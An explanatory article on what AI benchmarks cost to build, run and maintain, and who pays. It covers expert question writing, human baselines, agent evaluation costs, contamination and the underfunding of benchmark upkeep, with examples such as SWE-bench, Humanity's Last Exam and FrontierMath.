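# Who pays for AI benchmarks, what they cost, and how funding shapes what is measured

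## What is an AI benchmark, and what has to be paid for?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Companies report benchmark scores when they release a model, customers consult them when choosing one, and governments draw on them in testing and regulation. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which a dataset and a metric count as a benchmark once a community of researchers has adopted them as a shared way to compare methods.

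It takes money to build a benchmark, run AI systems on it, and maintain it afterwards, though the maintenance often isn't done.

### One coding task and the terms around it

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether AI systems can repair software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login check queried the user database even when the username was missing. The human programmers who fixed this added a few lines that end the check early if either the username or the password is missing.

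That repair job is one *item*, meaning one question or task in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The AI system receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests, and has to write a change to the code. Some tests fail on the old code and pass only once the bug is gone. Others pass before and after a correct repair, and check that the change hasn't broken something else. The system gets credit for the item only if every test passes, and its score is the share of items it passes.

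An agent is an AI system that can open files, run commands and try again after a failure. An *agent run* is one attempt by an agent at one item; some papers call it a "trial" or "rollout". A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs a *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The choice of scaffold can change scores a lot. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one scaffold than with another on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers raised the time limit to 32 times the original, so the weaker scaffold was mainly slower.

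A score of 10% could be poor or impressive, depending on how hard the items are. A *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, helps show which it is. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that these baselines also be statistically robust. The original repair for the Django item shows only that somebody could fix the bug. To establish a baseline, several programmers would have to attempt the same repair from the same bug report.

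Benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is *saturated* when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A benchmark is *contaminated* when its test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet of the Django bug report, the model reproduced the human programmers' repair. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could recall the repair or the exact problem text for at least some SWE-bench items.

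The usual defence is a *private holdout*, a set of items that the makers keep unpublished so that nobody can train on them. NIST, the US standards agency, has started an evaluation programme in which developers cannot expose their models to the test data in advance, as PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders cannot check hidden items for mistakes, and someone has to run the test on everyone's behalf. Private holdouts may not always help users either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers, regulators and funders. Private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of the simulated benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

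### From design to retirement

Reuel and colleagues divide a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. A finer division shows better where the money goes.

| Stage | Main expense | Once or repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Expert time | Once per version |
| Writing items | Expert time | Once per item |
| Checking items | Expert and engineer time | Before release, then at every audit |
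| Human baselines | Participants' time | Once, and again if the items change much |
| Building the software | Engineers | Mostly once, with later upkeep |
| Running models | Model use and computing | For every new model |
| Grading | Computing, or expert time where no program can grade | With every run |
| Correcting errors | Engineer and expert time | Repeatedly |
| Replacing worn-out items | Expert time | Repeatedly |
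| Retirement | A little engineer time | Once |

Design means deciding which ability to test, which tasks would show it and how to score them. Benchmark makers can collect existing material, as SWE-bench's makers did with bug reports, or ask experts to write new tasks. Collecting material reduces the cost of writing but raises the cost of checking, because programmers wrote those bug reports and tests for one another, not as exam questions. To produce a cleaner edition called SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 items, for a total of more than 5,000 reviews. The finished edition kept 500 items. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI had specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach the company calls resource-intensive.

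A benchmark needs software as well as questions. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a packaged computing environment, a reference solution, grading code, and limits on time, memory and processors. Benchmark makers should also supply scripts that let outsiders repeat the published results, but Reuel and colleagues found no easy-to-run script of this kind for 17 of the 24 benchmarks they assessed.

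Running a benchmark is the first cost that grows with use, because each new model has to be tested on the items. Careful testers run each model several times, since its score can vary between runs, and each extra run adds to the cost. The makers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither repeated their runs nor reported any statistical uncertainty. NAAIMES advises evaluators to weigh the number of items and runs against their budget, and notes that outside evaluators are often short of resources.

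Grading costs little when a program can do it, as with the Django repair. Essays and medical advice need a human or a second AI model to grade them. When a model does the grading, NAAIMES recommends comparing its grades with human judgements on a representative sample, so some human labour is still needed. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for machines to score.

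Replacing worn-out items means writing and checking new ones. Some programmes also plan from the start to grow. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map v1.0* describes a plan to add material in phases until the programme covers something like hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. Retiring a benchmark should be cheap by comparison. Its makers archive the data and code, mark it as retired and tell users what to move to. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes criteria for retirement and notes that today's leading models need no special training for a given benchmark, so testers can apply the successor to the same models at once.

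Most building costs come before release. Running costs rise with the number of models tested, and anyone who wants a score can pay them, including the model's developer, an outside evaluator and the benchmark's makers. Maintenance costs continue as long as people rely on the benchmark, even if its makers no longer have a grant.

### Where the money comes from

Foundations make grants to universities and nonprofit groups that build benchmarks or test models. Governments give research grants and fund public institutes that run tests themselves. AI developers build their own benchmarks, and some also pay outsiders to build or run them. Some evaluators sell tests, data and evaluation services, sometimes to the companies whose models they evaluate. In-kind support is help other than money, such as free model use or computing time.

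A single project can draw on nearly all of these. The acknowledgements in Buchanan and colleagues' Terminal-Bench paper list the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation, the McKnight Foundation, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, many other companies and a programme that gives out cloud-computing credits. They give no amounts, so a reader cannot tell who paid for which part of the work.

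### Why upkeep is harder to fund than a launch

A single launch grant is not enough to fund a benchmark, because even a carefully checked one needs repairs after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and deliberate attempts to cheat its tests before it came out. Within months, its public trackers held more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks and found that 28 needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 57% of those 28, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In one case, the tests required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or website the task depended on. In 29%, the task's computing environment or its limits on time, memory or disk space interfered with a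 correct solution. The outside changes matter most for a budget, because review before release cannot catch changes that happen later.

SWE-bench has had the same problem for longer. Its Verified edition, a set of 500 items, took 5,000 reviews to produce. Less than two years later, OpenAI re-examined 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that a correct repair could fail. This rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose items that a model struggled with. But even if every other item were sound, about one in six of the 500 would be defective. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-Bench Pro, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks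 were broken and retracted its recommendation.

Benchmarks made of plain questions and answers do somewhat better, though not uniformly. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets that removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in a medical one. The report also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors.

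Uncorrected mistakes in one benchmark can also spread to others. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were *less* likely than weaker ones to match the answer key. When that happens, the key is probably wrong. In one such item, the answer marked as preferred said that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. A panel of strong AI models, not human specialists, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. Some errors came from older datasets whose items later benchmark makers had copied without rechecking.

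The harm from such faults depends on how the benchmark is used. After the Terminal-Bench repairs, scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. The faulty version was good enough to show roughly which agents were strong, but not to choose between two agents ranked next to each other. Rankings can change more, as in an example from Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), where the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers corrected a benchmark.

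These repairs are useful, but few people make them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test for behaviour such as producing hate speech or harmful advice. Four had not updated their benchmark since publication and had no plans to. The researchers recruited the five mainly through their own contacts and social media, and so small a group cannot represent the whole field. One developer had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost motivation because he could not find out whether anyone was using it. Another needed fresh data, which is hard to get in his area, mental health. The one who did update his benchmark assumed that AI companies would absorb any published prompt almost immediately, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and treated benchmark development as a recurring cost.

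The interviewees working in industry tested their products with internal tests instead of published benchmarks, and constantly revised those tests using user logs and feedback. As a result, the makers of public benchmarks lack the information they need to decide what to fix and whether the fix is worth paying for.

Funders have their own reasons to prefer launching a benchmark to maintaining it. A launch produces a dataset, a paper and a first table of scores by a fixed date. Maintenance has no end date, leaves little to show when it goes well, and benefits every user, including those who contribute nothing. These are reasons to expect too little maintenance, though no one has yet measured the shortfall in money. The field's habits are consistent with that expectation. Sanmi Koyejo, whose group at Stanford looks for faulty items and wants to replace what it calls a "publish-and-forget" approach,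 told Stanford HAI that most benchmark developers accept the need for more reliable measurement but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. For maintenance, Reuel and colleagues require only that someone has checked the code within the past year, that users have a working feedback channel, and that the makers name a contact person. The 24 benchmarks averaged 9.7 points out of 15, just under the 10 that the researchers regard as reasonably good.

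AI is making part of this work cheaper. OpenAI credits AI agents with finding flaws that would until recently have been too costly to look for. But people still have to review the results. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine every Terminal-Bench task and propose repairs. The agents flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, but only 57% of the flagged tasks were repaired, so a human had to decide each case. Repairs also add an ongoing cost, because old scores no longer compare cleanly with new ones. To measure the effect of their repairs, the researchers ran 19 agents on both versions of the benchmark. They wanted to repeat this with longer time limits, but could afford to do so for only some of the agents.

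## What does it cost to write expert test questions?

When experts write a benchmark, its makers pay for the questions that fail as well as for those that end up in the test. A rough formula for the cost of each surviving item is:

cost per usable item = (writing hours × pay + checking hours × pay) × (1 + overhead) ÷ share of items that survive checking

In an illustrative case, one expert spends 5 hours writing a question, other experts spend a total of 4 hours checking it, and everyone earns $100 an hour, so labour costs $900 per candidate question. Overhead of 40%, for things like recruitment, management and software, raises that to $1,260. If half the candidates pass the checks, each usable question costs $2,520, and a benchmark of 300 questions costs $756,000.

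With the other inputs held fixed, the survival share changes the result as follows:

| Share surviving | Candidates needed for 300 items | Cost per usable item | Cost of 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 333 | $1,400 | $420,000 |
| 75% | 400 | $1,680 | $504,000 |
| 50% | 600 | $2,520 | $756,000 |
| 25% | 1,200 | $5,040 | $1,512,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | $12,600 | $3,780,000 |

A drop from 90% to 75% adds $280 to each usable item. A drop of the same size from 25% to 10% adds $7,560.

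Benchmark makers can lower the cost of each usable question by rejecting bad candidates early. The formula assumes that experts fully check every candidate, including those that fail. If the failing half were rejected before any expert checked them, each usable question would cost $1,960 instead of $2,520. When a benchmark is meant to be hard, AI models can do this first screening, because a question that current models already answer correctly is too easy to include.

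### Prizes, piece rates and unpaid hours

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of questions in over a hundred academic subjects, used such a filter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that the models would get wrong. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The organisers published 2,500, about one in five of those reviewed, and kept some others as a private set.

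The filter also lets through questions with wrong answers, because models usually fail to match a wrong answer. Human reviewers then have to catch these mistakes, but HLE's reviewers, who held graduate degrees, did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. To find more errors, the organisers audited 300 questions at a time, ran a public programme for reporting errors, and had students solve a sample of questions in full. After this work, they estimated that experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the public questions.

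Some of those disagreements were the reviewers' mistakes. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. In a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the disagreement rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Using a single reviewer costs less, but it can lead benchmark developers to discard good questions.

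HLE's best-known cost is its $500,000 prize pool, which offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 per published question, but the average is a poor guide to what the work was worth because most accepted questions won no money. Their writers received co-authorship of the paper instead. One contributor reports 14 accepted questions and a total prize of $500, or about $36 each, on a web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If contributors had charged $100 an hour and spent five hours on each published question, writing those questions alone would have cost $1.25 million. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, so the organisers got a lot of expert labour for little cash. Benchmark makers who need new questions every year may struggle to repeat this.

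FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, relied on paid authors. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The 2024 rates appear in Epoch AI's job advert *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, which does not name the benchmark but matches its description. Full-time authors would get $2,000 a month, plus $300 to $1,000 for each acceptable question, depending on difficulty. Epoch AI expected them to earn about $10,000 a month on average.

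Those figures allow a rough estimate of the hours. An author earning $10,000 a month would receive $8,000 of it in question fees, for 8 to 27 questions. At about 167 working hours a month, each question would take 6 to 21 hours, including time spent reviewing other authors' work, and the pay would be around $60 an hour. At these rates, 300 problems would cost roughly $110,000 to $375,000 in authors' pay, plus the cost of management and later corrections.

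A year later, harder problems cost far more. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that an author earned $7,500 for each problem in FrontierMath's fourth and most difficult tier that OpenAI's o4-mini model could not solve. Thirty mathematicians met for a weekend in 2025 to finish the set and found ten such problems. If each of them worked two eight-hour days, a successful problem took 48 hours of work, which was rewarded at about $156 an hour. They may also have brought ideas they had worked on earlier, which would lower that rate. Failed problems earned nothing, so part of the $7,500 presumably compensated authors for that risk.

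The problem writers also had to check one another's work, but many errors got through. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a proper check can take as long as the writing. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350 in the full set. Repairing a problem is usually better than discarding it. If Epoch had thrown out all 147 faulty problems, the original cost per remaining problem would have risen by 72%. By repairing most of them, it kept 338 problems but needed a second round of expert review.

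Epoch's newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch added them. There is no known answer to compare with, so for each problem a mathematician also builds a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed solution is correct. Epoch says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because both the problems and the verifiers take a lot of work. By the end of July 2026 the benchmark had 50 problems. Epoch has withdrawn another five, two of them because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

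Expensive questions can still be good value if they last. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes GPQA, a set of science questions from late 2023, as a costly, high-effort project in which many experts reviewed each question. The experts also tried questions from other fields, which showed that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. He thinks models did not really saturate GPQA until the winter of 2025, two years later. The illustrative $756,000 benchmark would cost $31,500 per month of use if it stayed useful for two years, but $126,000 per month if it lasted only six months. Burnham advises releasing a small set of hard trial questions first. If models solve those, the makers can move to another project before paying for the rest.

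### Paying people to take the test

A human baseline adds to the cost because it requires paying people to attempt the questions. An attempt at a short question may take minutes, but an attempt at a task that resembles a day's work can cost as much as writing the task.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how long skilled people need for a task and how often AI systems complete the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years of relevant experience on average. Almost all the hours went into 558 of the attempts, because the other 249 were at tasks lasting 30 seconds or less. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded. For most of the tasks, only a successful attempt gives a usable time, so about half of these longer attempts were usable.

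In a 2026 analysis, METR assumed that expert engineering work costs $150 an hour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. As an illustration, the 2,529 hours would be worth about $380,000 at that rate. That is roughly $1,300 for each successful attempt at a longer task, or $4,600 for each of the 82 longer tasks that people attempted. The researchers estimated the time for another 21 tasks themselves, which is much cheaper but gives a weaker comparison.

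People account for most of the cost of RE-Bench, a 2024 METR benchmark that supplied some of these attempts, even though its tasks need expensive hardware. It has seven environments in which an agent or a person does research engineering on AI models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), its human baseline consisted of 71 expert attempts, each limited to eight hours on one to six H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. If every attempt had used its full time, the experts' 568 hours would be worth about $85,000 at $150 an hour. The chips would have cost at most about $8,500 at the article's rate of $2.50 per chip per hour.

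Market prices for ordinary software work are on a similar scale. Kwa and colleagues note that SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs that paid more than $1 million in total, or about $700 each on average. Hiring three people to repeat every job at that price, to see how much their results varied, would cost about $3 million.

Evaluators look for ways to cut costs. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, has a human baseline for only 4 of its 20 papers. The researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three attempts at each paper. After a week they extended only the best of the three and used it as the expert score, so the baseline represents a strong result rather than a typical one. The attempts also needed to be long, because OpenAI's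 o1 model was ahead early on and the human baseline overtook it only after 24 hours.

A competition can be cheaper still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150 for 4.5 hours of problem-solving, or about $33 an hour, with a $10,000 prize pool for the top performers. That is far below the rate for writing the problems. As with HLE, money may not have been the only draw, since participants may also have valued competing alongside leading mathematicians.

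The choice of people can matter more than the number of attempts. When Kwa and colleagues compared two groups on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. The agents performed as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. An evaluator could therefore pay for many careful attempts and still get a misleading baseline if the people hired lack the background that users of the score assume.

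### Competing for the same experts

People who can write hard questions can also sell their time for other AI work, such as producing training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives figures from one marketplace for this work, micro1, which recruits and vets professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data compare what more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned per hour on the platform with what they reported earning in their main jobs.

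The average premium was about 15% to 25%. It was close to zero for routine tasks and 35% to 50% in the top quartile of task difficulty and credential scarcity. Esposito and Zhang also sorted tasks into four groups by a score that combined a difficulty rating, completion time and variation in quality. After they controlled for profession, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest group than for the easiest. The gap remained large when they also controlled for completion time. In law, the highest premiums went to work such as interpreting statutes and analysing novel precedents. In medicine, they went to unusual cases that required combining several kinds of evidence.

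Esposito and Zhang read this as a sign that good judgement is scarce, which supports an assumption in their formal model that harder items cost ever more to write. The data fit that reading, but contractors often ask for more per hour because the work is irregular, which could account for part of the average premium. The figures come from a single platform that sells this labour, and the detailed wage study behind them is still in preparation. They cover pay for AI tasks in general, so they do not show what a benchmark maker pays for a test question.

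The premium can still serve as a rough budget allowance. A 50% premium raises the rate for an expert who ordinarily earns $100 an hour to $150, and the cost of the illustrative item from $2,520 to $3,780. A fall in the survival share from one half to one third would raise the cost by the same amount. Paying a 50% premium for better authors therefore lowers the cost per surviving item if they raise the survival share from one third to more than one half.

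### Can AI write the questions?

AI has made some kinds of test question very cheap to produce. *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns recent mathematics papers into test problems. The system picks out theorems with computable results from about 400 papers. One AI agent turns each theorem into a template with adjustable numbers, another writes a program that fills in the numbers and calculates the answer, and a third runs the program and checks the output. This process produced 891 templates. The paper puts the cost of model use at under $10 per finished problem and contrasts this with HLE's prize pool and nearly 1,000 contributors.

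One of their examples shows what such a price includes. It uses a theorem about the "energy" of a certain network of permutations, a number computed from the network's structure. The theorem gives a formula for this number whenever the size *n* is prime. The program puts a prime, such as 181, into the formula. Automatic checks for this template confirm that *n* is on the list of allowed primes, that the code runs and that the answer is greater than zero. If the AI had copied the formula wrongly, the question could still pass all three checks.

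Experts therefore had to check the mathematics. They took a random sample of 100 problems, solved them from scratch, compared the programs with the original theorems, and agreed with the system's result in 98% of cases. This is a good result, although with a sample of that size the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Most of the money probably went on these checks. If each took four hours at $100 an hour, the sample would have cost $40,000, compared with less than $9,000 for model use on one problem from each template. Checking one problem from every template this way would cost about $356,000. The saving comes from replacing human question writers and from leaving most of the problems unchecked by experts.

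The method can produce fewer kinds of problems than human authors can. It excludes theorems that only show that something exists, because a program cannot calculate an answer for them. The problems it did produce were still useful for comparing models. The researchers removed any problem that all their screening models solved consistently, and the best model they then tested, GPT-5.2, scored 49.4%.

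People building other benchmarks use AI more as an assistant. On a 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled his speed building a software benchmark, but warned that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham said that the bottleneck for Open Problems was having the idea for a problem, and that AI systems were not so good at finding ones that met the benchmark's unusual requirements. His own review of every problem was another limit.

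In the illustrative case, halving the writing time lowers the cost of a usable question from $2,520 to $1,820. If AI did all the writing for free, and experts still spent four hours on each candidate question and accepted half of them, the cost would fall to $1,120. If the AI-written questions were worse and experts accepted only 22%, the cost would return to $2,520, because experts would spend most of their time on questions they reject.

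AI can also help check questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but planned a thorough human review before publishing corrected scores. In its June release, Epoch changed or removed more problems than the AI-assisted review had flagged.

In mathematics, computers can also do more of the checking. Grading written proofs takes a lot of expert labour, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, since a valid proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems. An existing Google project supplied 50 of the translations, and Epoch had AI write the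 other 18. These 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and warn that errors may remain.

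## What does it cost to run an evaluation?

Once a benchmark's questions are ready, the cost of putting one model or agent through them is roughly:

cost of one evaluation = tasks × repeats × (model use + computing + grading)

The amounts in brackets are for one attempt at one task. Model use is what the developer charges for access to the model, priced by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Tokens the model writes (output) cost more than tokens it reads (input). Computing covers the machines an agent works on. Grading covers the people or AI models that mark the result.

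PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, has only 20 tasks, but they are long and therefore expensive to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the costs for an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model. Model use costs about $400 a paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Each attempt also occupies an A10, a fairly modest Nvidia chip, for 12 hours, which at $1.50 an hour adds $360 for all 20. Grading with a smaller model, o3-mini, costs $66 a paper, or $1,320. The total is about $9,700, which the article rounds to $9,500.

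| PaperBench, one attempt at each paper | Model use | Chips | Grading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, o3-mini as grader | $8,000 | $360 | $1,320 | $9,680 |
| Full test, o1 as grader | $8,000 | $360 | $16,600 | $24,960 |
| Code-only version | $4,000 | none | $200 | $4,200 |

With the stronger grader, two thirds of the money would go to grading. OpenAI made the code-only version because many groups could not afford the full test. This version doesn't run the agent's code, so it cannot test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

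Grading costs also depend on how many graders check each answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, grades one of its tests with three models from different developers so that no developer's models get an advantage. Only one of the three grades each point, which costs about a third as much as using all three.

### What 21,730 agent runs cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a project based at Princeton University, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of what it costs to test agents. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, so the team's own bill was probably smaller.

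The $40,000 does not include the engineering work. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the team wrote shared software. That software also cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines.

Costs varied widely around the average of $1.84. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out 300 tasks on websites, the average was more than $450. GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, cost from $7.80 to $2,829 for one agent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The team never ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the whole project.

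Token prices explain part of the range. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The scaffold also affects the cost, because it determines how much text the model reads and how many steps it takes.

Higher spending often did not lead to a better score. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577, about nine times as much. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another 57.6% for $1,686. The researchers also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave an equal or lower score.

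But choosing the cheapest setup can make a comparison unfair. Claude models did better with the more expensive of the two web-browsing scaffolds, and OpenAI's models did better with the other. Testing every model with the cheaper scaffold would have put Claude models at a disadvantage. The fairest comparison might use the best scaffold for each model, but the evaluator has to pay to test several combinations to find it.

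Some of the money also goes on results that nobody can use. Kapoor and colleagues paid for a set of runs on TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, but had to leave the results out after discovering that the scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test.

### Why one run isn't enough

The $40,000 paid for about one attempt by each agent at each task, which gives a noisy score. One of HAL's coding benchmarks has 50 tasks. If an agent had a 60% chance of solving each of them, its score would usually fall between 46% and 74%. With eight attempts at each task, the range would narrow to about 55% to 65%. That would cost eight times as much for a range just under three times narrower, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Repeated attempts also don't reduce the error from using only 50 tasks.

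Measuring reliability also requires repeated runs. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on agents' costs, distinguishes two measures. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves every time. A mathematician looking for one correct proof may care about pass@k, while an airline that lets an agent change bookings needs a high pass^k.

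An agent's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, can be far higher than its pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed. If an agent had the same 60% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, its pass@8 would be above 99.9% and its pass^8 only 1.7%. In a well-known result from TAU-bench, an agent solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% of them in all eight runs. Since 25% is far above 1.7%, the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, and a single run cannot show which tasks are which.

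Running each HAL evaluation eight times would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Comparing six agents on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost about $170,000. Weak agents aren't necessarily cheap to test, since failed runs can cost as much as successful ones. By April 2026, the HAL team had paused testing new models to work on reliability.

Evaluators with limited money have to decide where repeated attempts matter most. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, which requires 6,252 attempts from each model. The company asks 3,000 factual questions once each but gives each of 40 hard physics problems five attempts, which makes sense because chance affects the score more in a small set. But agents attempt a set of 91 long office tasks only once, possibly because of cost, since an agent can take up to 500 steps on each task. In July 2026,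 Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 took an average of 103 steps at its highest setting.

### Which tests can evaluators shorten?

Evaluators can also save money by using fewer tasks, which works very well for static tests, where a model answers each question once without tools. HELM, a broad test of language models from Stanford, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Other researchers later got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another group cut the multiple-choice test MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

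Such large cuts are possible because most questions add little to a ranking. If nearly every model gets a question right, or nearly every model gets it wrong, the answers don't help to order them. Many of the remaining questions separate the same strong models from the same weak ones, so a few of these questions can replace the rest. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can help evaluators choose those few by estimating how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak models. A ranking also requires less precision than a score. Evaluators can sort the models roughly with a short test and spend the rest of their budget on those near the top.

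Agent evaluations can be shrunk by a factor of only about 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking. The best-known method keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since those best distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. But agent benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of tasks, so there are fewer redundant ones to remove. The result of each task is also noisier, and each remaining task must still be run in full. New scaffolds can change which tasks are hard, which makes past results a less reliable guide.

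Running a fraction of a benchmark's tasks doesn't necessarily cost the same fraction of the full price. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of choosing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. Running all of them cost about $225 for a typical agent. Running 20% of them cost $41 to $80, or 18% to 36% of the full price, depending on the selection method. Some methods picked tasks that took agents longer.

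An evaluator who only needs to find a good agent, rather than rank them all, can save more. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tests a method called successive halving, in which the evaluator runs every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half, runs the survivors on more tasks, and repeats this until few agents remain. On SWE-bench, this met the researchers' target for a good choice at 6.6% of the cost of running every agent on every task. The researchers used stored results from past runs, so the method still needs to be tested on new ones.

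For each of seven HAL benchmarks, the same researchers listed the agents for which no cheaper agent scored as well. Each step up a list leads to an agent that costs more and scores higher, but in 27 of 35 steps the researchers could not establish from the data that the more expensive agent was better. Many agent benchmarks therefore already have too few tasks for the comparisons people make with them, at least when each agent attempts each task only once.

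Evaluators can save very little on benchmarks that require training a model. The Well, a collection of 16 datasets of physics and biology simulations, tests how well different neural network designs learn from them. To test one design, researchers train it on each dataset at five learning rates, which control how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data. Each training run takes 12 hours on an H100 chip, so the full test takes 960 chip-hours, or about $2,400 at $2.50 an hour. Testing the trained models on fewer examples saves almost nothing, because nearly all the money goes to training. Researchers could leave out some datasets, but they would then learn less about the design.

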